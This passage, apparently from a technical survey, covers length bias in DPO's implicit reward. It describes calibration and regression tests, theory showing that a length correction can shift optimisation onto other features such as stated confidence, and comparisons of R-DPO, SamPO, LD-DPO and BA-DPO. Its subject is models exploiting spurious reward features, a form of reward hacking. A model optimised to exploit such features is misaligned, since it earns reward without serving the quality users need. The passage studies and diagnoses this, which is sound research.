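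A similar error can arise when the value of length is not linear. Suppose, in the spirit of the *Cheems* result, that the log-odds of annotators preferring the longer answer are +0.5 when it is 100 tokens longer and −0.5 when it is 600 tokens longer. If 98% of the pairs have the smaller gap and the model can learn only a fixed reward per token, the best fit gives the answer that is 600 tokens longer a reward about 1.6 higher than the shorter one. The overestimate is largest where there are the fewest data, and the model moves into that range when its answers grow longer than those it was trained on.

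Real language models have billions of parameters and can surely distinguish crude padding from useful detail to some extent, so these examples exaggerate the problem. A small model, or one that training keeps close to its reference, is less able to learn the distinction, which would fit the regressions by Rafailov and colleagues. One could test this directly by sorting pairs by whether the extra text is useful, collecting enough labels to estimate the log-odds for each kind of pair, and checking whether changing their proportions in training changes the reward for padding.

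## How to test a trained model

Two standard methods for checking probability forecasts can test whether the implicit reward favours longer answers more than the annotators do. Both compare the reward with preference labels, so they cannot test whether the annotators are right to favour longer answers. Every test in this section needs the log-probability of each answer under both the trained model and the reference model, and the β used in training.

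### Calibration by length gap

A reward margin implies a probability, σ(Δ), that an annotator will choose the first of two answers. If the margins match the annotators' log-odds, annotators choose the first answer in about 70% of the pairs with a prediction of 70%, and this holds for any length gap. To check it:

1. Take labelled pairs whose prompts did not appear in training. On training pairs, the loss has already pushed the margins towards the recorded choices, so the predictions are too confident.
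2. Put the two answers of each pair in random order and compute Δ as the implicit reward of the first minus that of the second. Datasets usually list the chosen answer first, and in that order the first answer would win every time.
3. Group the pairs by length gap (tokens in the first answer minus tokens in the second).
4. In each group, compare the mean of σ(Δ) with the share of pairs in which the annotator chose the first answer.

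Suppose the first answer is much longer in 400 pairs. The mean prediction for these pairs is 0.70, but annotators chose the first answer only 62% of the time. The standard error of the observed share is √(0.62 × 0.38/400), or 0.024, so the difference of 0.08 is more than three standard errors. The implicit reward therefore overestimates the longer answer relative to the labels. If annotators had chosen the first answer 78% of the time, the reward would underestimate it. Pairs whose second answer is much longer can be added to the group by swapping their answers.

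The standard error assumes independent judgments. In MultiPref, four annotators judged every pair, so 400 judgments may come from only 100 pairs. If two judgments of the same pair have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to about 0.033. Resampling whole prompts gives a standard error that accounts for this correlation. Detecting small errors takes a lot of data. A difference of 0.03 reaches two standard errors only with about 1,000 independent pairs in the group.

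### Separating length from overall scale

The mismatch in this example may have nothing to do with length. Long training can make all margins too large, whatever the lengths of the answers. A margin of 0.85 gives a prediction of 70%, and 0.58 times that margin gives 62%, so a model whose margins are all too large by the same factor could produce the same result. A logistic regression on the same pairs can tell the two explanations apart:

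logit P(first answer preferred) = aΔ + b(T_1 − T_2)

The logit is the log-odds, and T_1 and T_2 are the token counts. The formula has no constant term because swapping the two answers must reverse the sign of the log-odds. If the margins match the labels, a is 1 and b is 0. If a is below 1, the margins are too large overall, and if a is above 1, they are too small. If b is negative, the reward overestimates longer answers relative to the labels, and if b is positive, it underestimates them.

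The table shows what each explanation implies for pairs with a margin of 0.85, if "much longer" means 150 tokens.

| First answer is | Prediction | First answer wins if a = 0.58, b = 0 | First answer wins if a = 1, b = −0.0024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 tokens longer | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| Equally long | 70% | 62% | 70% |
| 150 tokens shorter | 70% | 62% | 77% |

Pairs of equal length determine a, because the length term is zero for them. If the log-ratios are not multiplied by β, correct margins give a = β, so when β is 0.1, an a of 0.1 may only mean that this factor was left out.

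The regression can mislead when the implicit reward is noisy. Suppose that being longer adds 0.5 to the annotators' log-odds for an answer and also adds 0.5 to its margin, so the reward accounts for length correctly. The rest of the margin is the sum of signal and noise, each with a standard deviation of 1. Because the noise does not predict the labels, the fitted a is about 0.5. This halves the contribution of length to aΔ, and the missing 0.25 shows up as a positive b, which wrongly suggests that the reward underestimates longer answers. The comparison by groups is much less sensitive to noise. In this example, the mean prediction for the longer answers is 59% and their observed win rate is 60%. If a is well below 1 and b is positive, the grouped figures are more reliable.

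A single b can also hide errors that change direction, for example if the reward gives too little credit at moderate length gaps and too much at extreme ones. Fitting a separate coefficient for each range of gaps would reveal these errors.

Both methods use the annotators' log-odds as the standard, so neither can show that a length effect is an error in judging quality. Their results hold only for answers like those in the test pairs.

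### The held-out gap

Ferrara and colleagues use a coarser test that needs only the sign of the margin. They count an answer as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. The implicit reward is correct on a judgment if it is higher for the answer that the annotator chose. The held-out gap is then

accuracy on pairs with one long answer − accuracy on all other pairs

The threshold ensures that there are enough pairs both with and without a long answer. If the longer answer always counted as long, 99.5% of the comparisons in MultiPref would have one long answer, leaving almost no other pairs to compare them with. At a length ratio of 1.5, 58.7% of the judgments involve a pair with one long answer, compared with 73% at 1.25 and 21% at 3.

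For a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained with ordinary DPO, accuracy was 64.0% on pairs with one long answer and 52.1% on the others, a gap of 11.9 percentage points. Ferrara and colleagues reason that a length-biased model predicts the labels better specifically on pairs whose answers differ in length. If the gap approaches zero while accuracy on the other pairs holds, they conclude that the implicit reward no longer has this bias. They interpret a negative gap as a bias toward the shorter answer.

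A reward with no length bias can still have a nonzero gap, so zero is not always the right target. Suppose that one answer in every pair has a quality lead of 1, that the longer answer is better in half the pairs, and that annotators add 1.5 to their log-odds for a long answer. A reward that measures only quality then agrees with 73% of the judgments on pairs of similar length. On pairs with one long answer, it agrees with 92% when the longer answer is better and 38% when the shorter one is, which averages to 65%. Its gap is therefore −0.08. A reward that also copies the annotators' length bias agrees with 77% of the judgments on pairs with one long answer, so its gap is +0.04.

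The gap can also be positive without bias. Suppose the longer answer is always better by 1 in pairs with one long answer, and the better answer leads by only 0.5 in the other pairs. A reward that measures only quality is then 73% accurate on the first group and 62% accurate on the second. Conversely, a reward that ranks answers at random has a gap of zero, so the accuracy on pairs of similar length matters. It started at 52.1%, hardly above chance.

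It therefore helps to report how often the implicit reward ranks the long answer first. In the first example, the reward that measures only quality does this in 50% of the pairs, and the reward that copies the annotators does it in 100%.

The held-out gap is more useful for comparing models trained on the same labels, because the test pairs are identical and multiplying all margins by a constant does not change the gap. But small differences between models' gaps mean little. With 3,035 held-out judgments, as in MultiPref, the gap has a standard error of about 0.018 even if all the judgments are independent. The confidence intervals that Ferrara and colleagues report cover variation between three training runs, not the error from the limited number of test pairs.

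### Regression within prompts

A regression of implicit reward on length needs no labels, and it works on the model's own answers as well as on offline pairs. It must compare answers to the same prompt, because the unknown β log Z(x) differs between prompts. Subtract from each answer's reward the average reward for its prompt, do the same for its length, and fit a line to the results:

slope = Σ (T − average T for the prompt)(r − average r for the prompt) / Σ (T − average T for the prompt)²

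For prompts with only two answers, this amounts to regressing the margin on the length gap without a constant.

A regression that pools answers from all prompts can give the opposite sign to one that compares answers within each prompt. Suppose a simple question has answers of 50 and 100 tokens with implicit rewards of 0 and 0.5, and a difficult question has answers of 300 and 350 tokens with rewards of −1 and −0.5. Within each prompt, the reward rises by 0.01 per token, but the pooled regression shows it falling by about 0.0035 per token.

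*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends the within-prompt version for DPO and extends it to several features at once, so that the coefficient for length is estimated with the other features held fixed. Counts, such as the number of exclamation marks, make poor features here because a short answer has room for only a few. Yes-or-no features and scores for the whole answer are less closely tied to length.

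The researchers tested the effect of pooling on five separate reward models, using AlpacaEval prompts with 64 answers each. The correlation between reward and length averaged 0.316 in absolute value when they pooled the prompts, but 0.103 within prompts. Most of the apparent length effect came from differences between prompts, which don't affect the choice among answers to the same prompt.

Running the test on the model's own answers involves sampling perhaps 16 answers to each of several hundred prompts and scoring them under both models. Answers that reach the token limit lack the end-of-answer token. That token's log-ratio is often strongly negative in a model that has learned to write more, so the rewards for these answers come out too high. The tester can either exclude them or raise the limit until few answers reach it.

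Offline pairs and the model's own answers need separate regressions. Park and colleagues got sharply different results for the two, and a combined regression would have hidden the difference.

A positive slope shows that longer answers get higher rewards, but not that those rewards are too high. Testing for overestimation requires comparing the slope with the annotators' preference for longer answers. If the implicit reward rises by 0.020 per token within prompts and the annotators' log-odds rise by 0.0145, an extra 100 tokens raises the reward by 0.55 too much. Both slopes must come from the same kind of answers, so testing the reward on the model's own answers requires new annotator judgments of them. With those judgments, the calibration by length gap can also be applied to the model's answers.

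### Local regression of reward on length

A straight line can miss an effect that appears only in very long answers. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits a curve instead, with a method called LOWESS or LOESS (locally weighted regression), and corrects the rewards with it. The algorithm takes the lengths and rewards of n answers and has two settings, a bandwidth f and a number of repetitions:

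1. For each answer, find the fraction f of the answers that are closest to it in length. With 900 answers and f = 1/3, these are the nearest 300.
2. Give each of them the weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance in length and D is the distance of the farthest one. An answer halfway out has a weight of 0.67, and the farthest has zero.
3. Fit a weighted straight line through these answers and read off its value at the length of the answer in question. Repeating this for every answer traces out the curve.
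4. Compute each answer's residual e (the distance between its reward and the curve) and the median residual s. Multiply the weights by (1 − (e/6s)²)², or by zero if e exceeds 6s, and fit the curve again. This reduces the influence of outliers.

The calibrated reward is the original reward minus the curve. When the curve serves only as a diagnostic, its slope at each length shows whether the implicit reward rises or falls with length. For instance, the reward might be flat up to 80 tokens and rise after that.

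Subtracting the whole curve assumes that answers of all lengths are equally good on average. If longer answers contain more useful detail, the correction removes credit that they deserve. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that for prompts on which the assumption fails, the method can subtract γ times the curve instead, where γ is a constant. The best γ on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs for testing reward models, was about 1.4. A γ above 1 removes more than the whole curve, which makes sense if the better answers in the benchmark tend to be shorter.

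The researchers behind *Reward Bias Substitution* re-tested the calibration with γ = 1 on the same five reward models. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the best of them, a procedure called best-of-N selection. On 512 held-out AlpacaEval prompts, the calibration cut the average pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116:

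| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation before | After calibration | Win rate against uncalibrated selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

For four of the five models, the calibrated reward favoured shorter answers within prompts. On grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), it favoured longer ones for all five, and the accuracy of the second model's selections fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The effects on AlpacaEval were small, and the model with the strongest remaining length correlation had the best win rate, though AlpacaEval adjusts its win rate for length, which may affect the comparison. The experiment shows that a curve fitted across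 prompts can fail within them, but a larger correlation within prompts did not reliably mean worse selections.

Pooling responses across prompts is even riskier for an implicit reward, because it omits the term β log Z(x), which varies by prompt. Fitting one curve with a separate constant for each prompt avoids this problem.

### Why a fixed test set cannot confirm a correction

Suppose a test finds a length bias, the developers apply a correction, and the test no longer finds the bias. The correction may have worked, but it may instead have caused the model to exploit some other feature, such as sounding confident, or removed credit that longer answers deserved. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on a fixed distribution of test answers can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the true quality of every test answer is known.

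The effect of a reward depends on which features occur together in the answers a model writes. If a model's longer answers are usually its better ones, rewarding length also promotes quality, so removing that reward makes the answers worse. If they are usually its worse ones, removing the reward makes the answers better. A test set written by other models may not show which is the case.

The proof uses a simple example in which three numbers describe each answer. These can stand for length, expressed confidence and quality. The learned reward is the sum of all three, although only quality matters. The correction removes length and leaves confidence plus quality. The three numbers are independent in the test answers. In the reference model's answers, they are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, but length may be correlated with the other two.

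Multiplying a normal distribution by e^(r/β), where r is a weighted sum of the features, moves its mean without changing its shape. The optimal model's average for a feature is 1/β times the weighted sum of that feature's covariances with all three. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by −1/β times the correlation between length and confidence, and average quality by −1/β times the correlation between length and quality. With β = 1, four reference models give four different outcomes:

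| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but another irrelevant feature changes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test answers, the learned reward, the corrected reward and the true quality are the same in all four rows, so any score computed from them must also be the same.

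The paper counts any change in an irrelevant feature, up or down, as "bias substitution" if quality does not improve. The third row therefore qualifies, even though confidence falls and the model does not exploit it more than before. The theorem would also hold if only increases counted. With a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, confidence would rise by 0.5 while quality fell by 0.1, and the test scores would still be identical.

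The proof depends on test answers that differ from the reference model's own. If the test answers are sampled from the reference model and β is known, weighting each answer by e^(r/β) shows what the optimal model would write. This works well only if training changes the model little. If the log-ratios r/β are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, 10,000 weighted answers are only about as informative as 180 unweighted ones. At a standard deviation of 3, they are about as informative as one.

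Scores based on rankings also don't measure the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged, but a model optimised for the halved reward behaves as if β had doubled. Since correcting a reward usually changes its scale, *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends reporting the standard deviation of the rewards before and after the correction.

Fixed tests can still predict answer quality fairly well on average, though they can't confirm that a particular correction worked. The paper cites an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the answers after best-of-N selection, and of 0.61 after reinforcement learning.

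### Extending the theorem to implicit rewards

The theorem concerns a reward that developers correct before they optimise a model for it, but DPO's implicit reward exists only after training. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes in an appendix that a trained model is always optimal for its own implicit reward, so the implicit reward can replace the learned reward in the theorem.

The theorem also holds for corrections applied to the implicit reward after training, such as the LOESS calibration, but only for scores that stay the same when every reward for a prompt changes by the same amount. Any score based on margins meets this condition. The restriction is necessary because the average implicit reward on the test answers contains β log Z(x), which differs between the four reference models and would make them distinguishable.

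The argument also requires the ratio of the two models' probabilities to stay within fixed bounds. The model in the earlier example, which halves the chance of stopping after every token, doesn't meet this requirement if answers can be arbitrarily long, but it does if answer length is capped.

Most length corrections for DPO, including Park and colleagues' penalty and Lu and colleagues' token sampling, instead change the loss or the data and retrain the model. The paper predicts that the same limit applies to these methods but gives no separate proof. This is reasonable, because what the retrained model writes still depends on more than the test answers show.

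A companion theorem gives a test that works for both kinds of correction. It identifies the outcome from the average quality of the model's own answers before and after the correction, together with the averages of the other irrelevant features. The test uses only the model's answers, so it doesn't matter how the developers produced the corrected model.

### A length penalty with side effects

The researchers demonstrated the problem with reinforcement learning rather than DPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts, using a Skywork reward model, and subtracted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens. They ran four training runs for each value of λ:

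| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free answers) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell by 15 percentage points. Training without the penalty left accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the drop. Measuring only length and MMLU would have shown no problem. Sycophancy, here the tendency to give up an answer when the user objects, showed no clear trend.

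*Reward Bias Substitution* attributes the result to optimisation pressure shifting from length to confidence, since reward models tend to score confident answers higher and a length penalty discourages hedging. The drop in accuracy is better established than this explanation. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, so most of the increase in calibration error comes from the drop in accuracy. The researchers did not measure whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty. They also used only one reward model and one starting model, and the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Even if the explanation is wrong, the experiment shows why developers should check the quality of a corrected model's own answers.

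Published work rarely includes the necessary checks. In a survey of 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning, none reported enough to establish a successful correction. For five of the methods, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only when the surveyors re-tested the method. Another twelve papers reported better answers from the optimised model but did not track the other features that theory requires. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of the optimised model's answers at all. The evidence for these corrections is compatible with several outcomes, and the survey does not imply that they failed.

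### The recommended protocol

For a DPO model, the protocol in *Reward Bias Substitution* amounts to sampling answers to the same prompts from the models before and after the correction and comparing them. If developers also plan to use the implicit reward to select answers or train another model, they should test it in that role, for example with best-of-N selection.

The comparison should cover true quality, length and a list of features that the correction did not target. The paper recommends including at least confidence and sycophancy, and also suggests formatting and hedging. A change counts only if it exceeds the sampling error. Testing many features produces false alarms. With ten independent features and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The paper's test allows this so that it misses fewer real changes, but a second sample of answers would be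 an easy way to confirm a finding.

Developers should repeat the test with at least two reference models of different origin, because the theorem shows that a correction can succeed with one reference model and fail with another. If they estimated the correction from test answers, they should also estimate it from a second set with different annotators, such as people instead of a language model.

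If quality falls, the next step is to apply the correction at partial strength. For example, if the full correction subtracts 0.01 per token, and subtracting 0.005 gives better answers than subtracting nothing, the full correction was too strong. If no partial strength helps, the length effect probably included credit for something useful, and scaling the correction will not fix the problem.

The protocol can rule out changes only in the features it measures. Because it compares averages, it can also miss a shift that makes some answers much longer and others much shorter. It also needs a measure of true quality. If that measure comes from a language model that scores long answers higher, a successful length correction will look like a loss of quality. The paper therefore recommends a judge that does not use the same criteria as the optimised reward, and questions with checkable answers are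 safer still.

### An order for running the tests

The cheapest tests come first, and their results determine which of the later ones are worth the cost.

1. Run the calibration by length gap on held-out pairs. If some groups are off, fit the regression with a and b to see whether the whole scale is wrong or only the credit for length.
2. Regress the implicit reward on length within prompts, separately for the offline pairs and the model's own answers. If the slopes differ, or if the model's answers are much longer than those in the test pairs, the first step does not settle how the reward treats the model's own answers. Fit the LOESS curve if the relation looks bent.
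3. Collect judgments on pairs of the model's own answers with a range of length gaps, and repeat the calibration on them.
4. To test against quality instead of the labels, score pairs in which the longer answer is a padded copy of the shorter one, with no new information. A clearly positive margin for the padded copy is an overestimate whatever annotators prefer. Have the trained model write the padding, because log-ratios depend on which model wrote the text.
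5. If these tests lead to a correction, follow the protocol with fresh answers from the models before and after it. The held-out gap is a quick way to compare several candidate corrections first, provided that nobody treats a gap of zero as proof of success.

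## What happens when the length effect is removed

Each published correction for length also tests an explanation of why DPO makes models wordy. One explanation is that longer answers contribute more terms to the margin, in which case equalising the number of terms should shorten the answers. Another is that annotators prefer long answers, in which case equalising the terms should do little, and accounting for that preference separately should work better.

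### What each correction changes

The six corrections below keep DPO's loss, −log σ(·), but change the number inside it. In ordinary DPO this number is the reward margin, Δ = β(T_w m_w − T_l m_l), where T is the number of tokens in an answer and m is the answer's mean token log-ratio. T_min is the number of tokens in the shorter answer.

| Method | Number inside the loss | Standard of error behind it |
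|---|---|---|
| R-DPO | Δ + α(T_w − T_l) | True quality, with α per token of the annotators' preference treated as bias |
| SamPO | β times the difference between sums over T_min random tokens from each answer; on average βT_min(m_w − m_l) | Equal length |
| LD-DPO | Δ, with tokens beyond position T_min counting only α as much | Between DPO's (α = 1) and equal length (α = 0) |
| LN-DPO | β(m_w − m_l) | Equal length |
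| SimPO | β times the difference in mean log-probability, minus γ | Quality per token, without a reference model |
| BA-DPO | Δ + θ(δ_w − δ_l), where δ is 1 for a long answer and 0 otherwise | True quality, with a learned amount θ treated as bias |

(The α in R-DPO is a number of reward points per token. The α in LD-DPO is a discount between 0 and 1.)

Park and colleagues derive R-DPO from the same goal as DPO, with a charge for every token the model writes:

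maximise: average of (r(x, y) − α|y|) over the model's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The optimal model is then proportional to π_ref · e^((r − α|y|)/β), and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x) + α|y|

This is why the length penalty has a plus sign in the loss. The implicit reward then only has to fit the part of the annotator's preference that length doesn't explain.

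BA-DPO, the method of Ferrara and colleagues, works the same way, except that it learns the size of the extra term while training the model. It can learn one θ for all annotators or a shared mean plus a deviation for each annotator. The deviations make little difference to the trained model, which doesn't receive the annotator's identity as input.

R-DPO and BA-DPO keep DPO's sum and assume that the problem is in the labels, whereas SamPO and LN-DPO accept the labels and assume that the problem is in the sum. LN-DPO differs from the averaged version that Lu and colleagues considered only in omitting the factor for average length, so it needs a much larger β. SimPO also drops the reference model. It compares the answers' mean log-probabilities directly and requires the chosen answer's mean to exceed the rejected answer's by a target amount γ.

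### One pair under each loss

In the pair from the section on gradients, the longer answer has 200 tokens, and its log-probability has risen from −300 to −296. The shorter answer has 100 tokens, and its log-probability has risen from −150 to −149. The mean log-ratios per token are therefore 0.02 and 0.01. The table gives z, the number inside the sigmoid in the loss, followed in brackets by the pair's weight in the next update, σ(−z).

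| Method and settings | Annotator chose the longer answer | Annotator chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.3 (0.43) | −0.3 (0.57) |
| SamPO, β = 0.1, on average | 0.1 (0.48) | −0.1 (0.52) |
| LD-DPO, β = 0.1, α = 0.5 | 0.2 (0.45) | −0.2 (0.55) |
| LN-DPO, β = 2 | 0.02 (0.50) | −0.02 (0.50) |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | −0.98 (0.73) | −1.02 (0.73) |
| R-DPO, β = 0.1, α = 0.005 | 0.8 (0.31) | −0.8 (0.69) |
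| BA-DPO, β = 0.1, θ = 0.8 | 1.1 (0.25) | −1.1 (0.75) |

The LD-DPO row assumes that the log-ratio is spread evenly over the answer and that both models get the same discount.

SamPO, LD-DPO and LN-DPO shrink the longer answer's lead in implicit reward, while R-DPO and BA-DPO enlarge it. All five are meant to make models less wordy, but it isn't obvious that opposite changes can both do that.

Suppose annotators prefer the longer answer with log-odds of 1, and training continues until the number inside the loss is 1. DPO then ends with a margin of 1. R-DPO ends with 0.5, because length accounts for the other 0.5, and BA-DPO ends with 0.2. SamPO has to make 0.1 × 100 × (m_w − m_l) equal to 1 (approximately, because the samples vary), so the two means must differ by 0.1. Its full margin, with every token counted, is then

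Δ = 1 + β(T_w − T_l)m_w

If the longer answer's mean is 0.1 and the shorter answer's is 0, the full margin is 2, twice what DPO would have learned from the same labels. If the longer answer's mean is −0.05, the full margin is 0.5.

The full margin, Δ, matters because training multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(Δ/β). This holds whatever loss a developer uses, since the model's probability for an answer is always a product over all its tokens. Suppose annotators are indifferent between two equally good answers of 100 and 200 tokens. SamPO and LN-DPO then push the two answers towards the same mean log-ratio per token, but neither loss depends on what that shared mean is. If it is +0.02, the total log-ratios are 2 and 4, and training has multiplied the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by about 7. If it is −0.02, training has divided those odds by about 7.

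Removing length from the loss still leaves the model with a length preference, which depends on whether log-ratios are positive or negative. They are positive on average in a model's own answers, which suggests that these corrections could make answers longer.

The prediction is different early in training. In the earlier example with a single end-token parameter, when the chosen answer is the longer one, sampling halves the push towards longer answers on the first step. SamPO might therefore produce shorter answers than DPO in a short run, but longer answers in a long run.

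### First results, from 2024

Park and colleagues compared R-DPO models at a low β with ordinary DPO models at β = 0.5, which wrote answers of about the same length. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, and the R-DPO models' win rates were higher by close to 20% on the HH dialogue data and close to 15% on the TL;DR summaries. But the lower β also gave the R-DPO models more freedom to move away from the reference model. At the same β, the length penalty raised win rates slightly on HH and lowered them slightly on TL;DR, and neither change was statistically significant. The experiment supports the view that a length penalty lets developers use a low β without getting long answers.

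One run on HH is more informative. The win rate of ordinary DPO peaked within the first tenth of a pass over the data, after which only length and KL divergence kept growing. With the length penalty, the win rate kept rising for two passes. The final model had a higher win rate than the one trained without a penalty, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so its bias favoured the model trained without the penalty.

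Lu and colleagues tested SamPO on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a strong baseline. The length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for differences in length. These are the results for Tulu2-13B-SFT trained on UltraFeedback:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.0% | 10.7% | 372 |
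| SamPO | 17.6% | 11.8% | 339 |
| Averaged version | 14.5% | 9.2% | 283 |
| R-DPO | 13.4% | 7.5% | 250 |
| SimPO | 7.8% | 5.2% | 336 |

SamPO leads DPO by 2.6 percentage points. With 805 prompts, the standard error of such a difference is about 1.8 points if the two results are independent, and probably less here because both models answered the same prompts. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, the lead was larger, 32.0% against 23.2%, and SamPO's answers were 11% shorter. Lu and colleagues also had 30 annotators judge answers from a 72-billion-parameter model. The annotators found 78% of the answers acceptable after SamPO and 72% after DPO.

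These results are good for SamPO as a training method but mixed as evidence that unequal token counts cause the problem. The averaged version also gives both answers the same number of terms, so if unequal counts were the problem, it should have helped about as much. It shortened the answers more than SamPO did, yet its length-controlled win rate was no better than DPO's. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the variation among tokens, which averaging removes. Alternatively, random sampling may help by adding noise, as dropout often does. Dropping the same share of tokens from both answers would separate the two explanations, because it would add the noise but keep the imbalance in length.

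Lu and colleagues blamed overestimated rewards for the lower benchmark average of the model trained only on pairs with a longer chosen answer. Their explanation implies a second prediction, that SamPO should raise this average, but it fell from 50.99 to 50.75. SamPO did produce a large gain on the opposite subset, where the chosen answer is always shorter, but as discussed earlier, that gain has more than one explanation.

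SamPO's effect on length was not consistent either. With Pythia 2.8B, it cut the average answer on HH from 250 tokens to 113 but raised the average on TL;DR from 54 to 70. The win rate against the starting model improved in both cases.

### What the LD-DPO results imply

Liu and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback, three from base models and three from chat models, and reported that LD-DPO made answers on AlpacaEval 2 between 7.8% and 37.9% shorter than DPO did. The largest reduction in their table, however, is 38.7%, from 235 tokens to 144. LD-DPO also had the highest length-controlled win rate of all the methods on all six models, 1.9 to 5.3 points above DPO's.

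Part of this lead may come from tuning. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of LD-DPO's α and reported the best. One of the ten was α = 1, which is equivalent to DPO, so the best value could hardly do worse than DPO. They ran R-DPO with a penalty of 0.05 per token, which is severe for answers of several hundred tokens because 20 extra tokens are enough to offset a preference with log-odds of 1.

The same experiments also tested SamPO independently. On AlpacaEval 2, all six models gave shorter answers and had higher length-controlled win rates with SamPO than with DPO, though most of the win-rate gains were smaller than Lu and colleagues had found. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to 80 questions and their follow-ups from 1 to 10, four of the six models scored lower with SamPO than with DPO.

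An ablation with Llama3-8B-Instruct bears directly on the theory behind LD-DPO. Liu and colleagues argue that long chosen answers make a model wordy and that suppressing long rejected ones need not affect length. Discounting the extra tokens of chosen answers should then do most of the work:

| Extra tokens discounted in | AlpacaEval 2, average tokens | MT-Bench, average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neither answer (DPO) | 393 | 323 |
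| Chosen answers only | 352 | 302 |
| Rejected answers only | 351 | 283 |
| Both | 308 | 247 |

Discounting only the rejected answers shortened the output just as much on AlpacaEval 2, and nearly twice as much on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues conclude from the table that both discounts are necessary, but the table also contradicts the asymmetry in their explanation.

On AlpacaEval 2, all six models gave shorter answers after LD-DPO training than before it. This is also puzzling, because a method that only stopped DPO from exaggerating length should leave answers about as long as they were, or somewhat longer if annotators reward useful detail.

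One possible explanation is a difference in which models get the discount. Liu and colleagues define the discounted probability for the trained model, π_θ, while the table of losses above applies the same discount to the reference model. If a developer discounts only the trained model, the longer answer in the example pair with α = 0.5 has a log-probability of −148 − 74 = −222 under the trained model and still −300 under the reference model. The number inside the loss is then 0.1 × (78 − 1) = 7.7 if the annotator chose the longer answer and −7.7 if not. Training would give almost no weight to pairs where the longer answer won and full weight to pairs where the shorter one won.

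This would make answers shorter than the starting model's, and discounting either side alone would contribute to the shortening, as in the ablation. It would also mean that LD-DPO works as a very strong length penalty, and that its success is little evidence about the sum of log-ratios. The fit is only suggestive. Training once with the discount on both models and once with it on the trained model alone would settle the question.

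### A comparison with real annotators, from 2026

Ferrara and colleagues first tested BA-DPO on data in which they had planted a bias. Every answer ended with a first name, and 60 simulated annotators tended to favour names typical of women and names typical of Black Americans. DPO raised the probability of the favoured names from about one half to between 0.96 and 0.99. BA-DPO removed 81–95% of that shift. An ideal correction would remove all of it, because a name has no bearing on the quality of an answer.

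The length experiments used MultiPref and its human judgments. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained in full, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. Each method ran three times with different random seeds, and each model answered 300 held-out prompts. "Removed" in the table is the share of DPO's increase in response length that a method undid. The held-out gap is the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs with one long answer minus its accuracy on the rest.

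| Model and method | Average tokens | Removed | Held-out gap | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, reference | 289 | – | – | −1.34 |
| 0.5B, DPO | 385 | – | 0.126 | −0.66 |
| 0.5B, SamPO | 421 | −38% | 0.088 | −0.76 |
| 0.5B, R-DPO | 311 | 77% | −0.040 | −0.74 |
| 0.5B, BA-DPO (one θ) | 341 | 45% | 0.019 | −0.66 |
| 0.5B, BA-DPO (per annotator) | 335 | 51% | 0.001 | −0.78 |
| 8B, reference | 310 | – | – | 4.85 |
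| 8B, DPO | 378 | – | 0.095 | 6.52 |
| 8B, SamPO | 383 | −7% | 0.061 | 6.70 |
| 8B, R-DPO | 317 | 89% | −0.038 | 5.73 |
| 8B, BA-DPO (one θ) | 344 | 50% | 0.034 | 6.10 |
| 8B, BA-DPO (per annotator) | 347 | 46% | 0.046 | 6.10 |

SamPO made the small model's answers longer than DPO did, at 421 tokens against 385. For the 8B model, the difference was within the noise (−7%, give or take 9). Equalising the token counts therefore undid none of the lengthening, while both methods that account for the annotators' preference undid a large part of it. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that unequal token counts are the main cause of wordiness.

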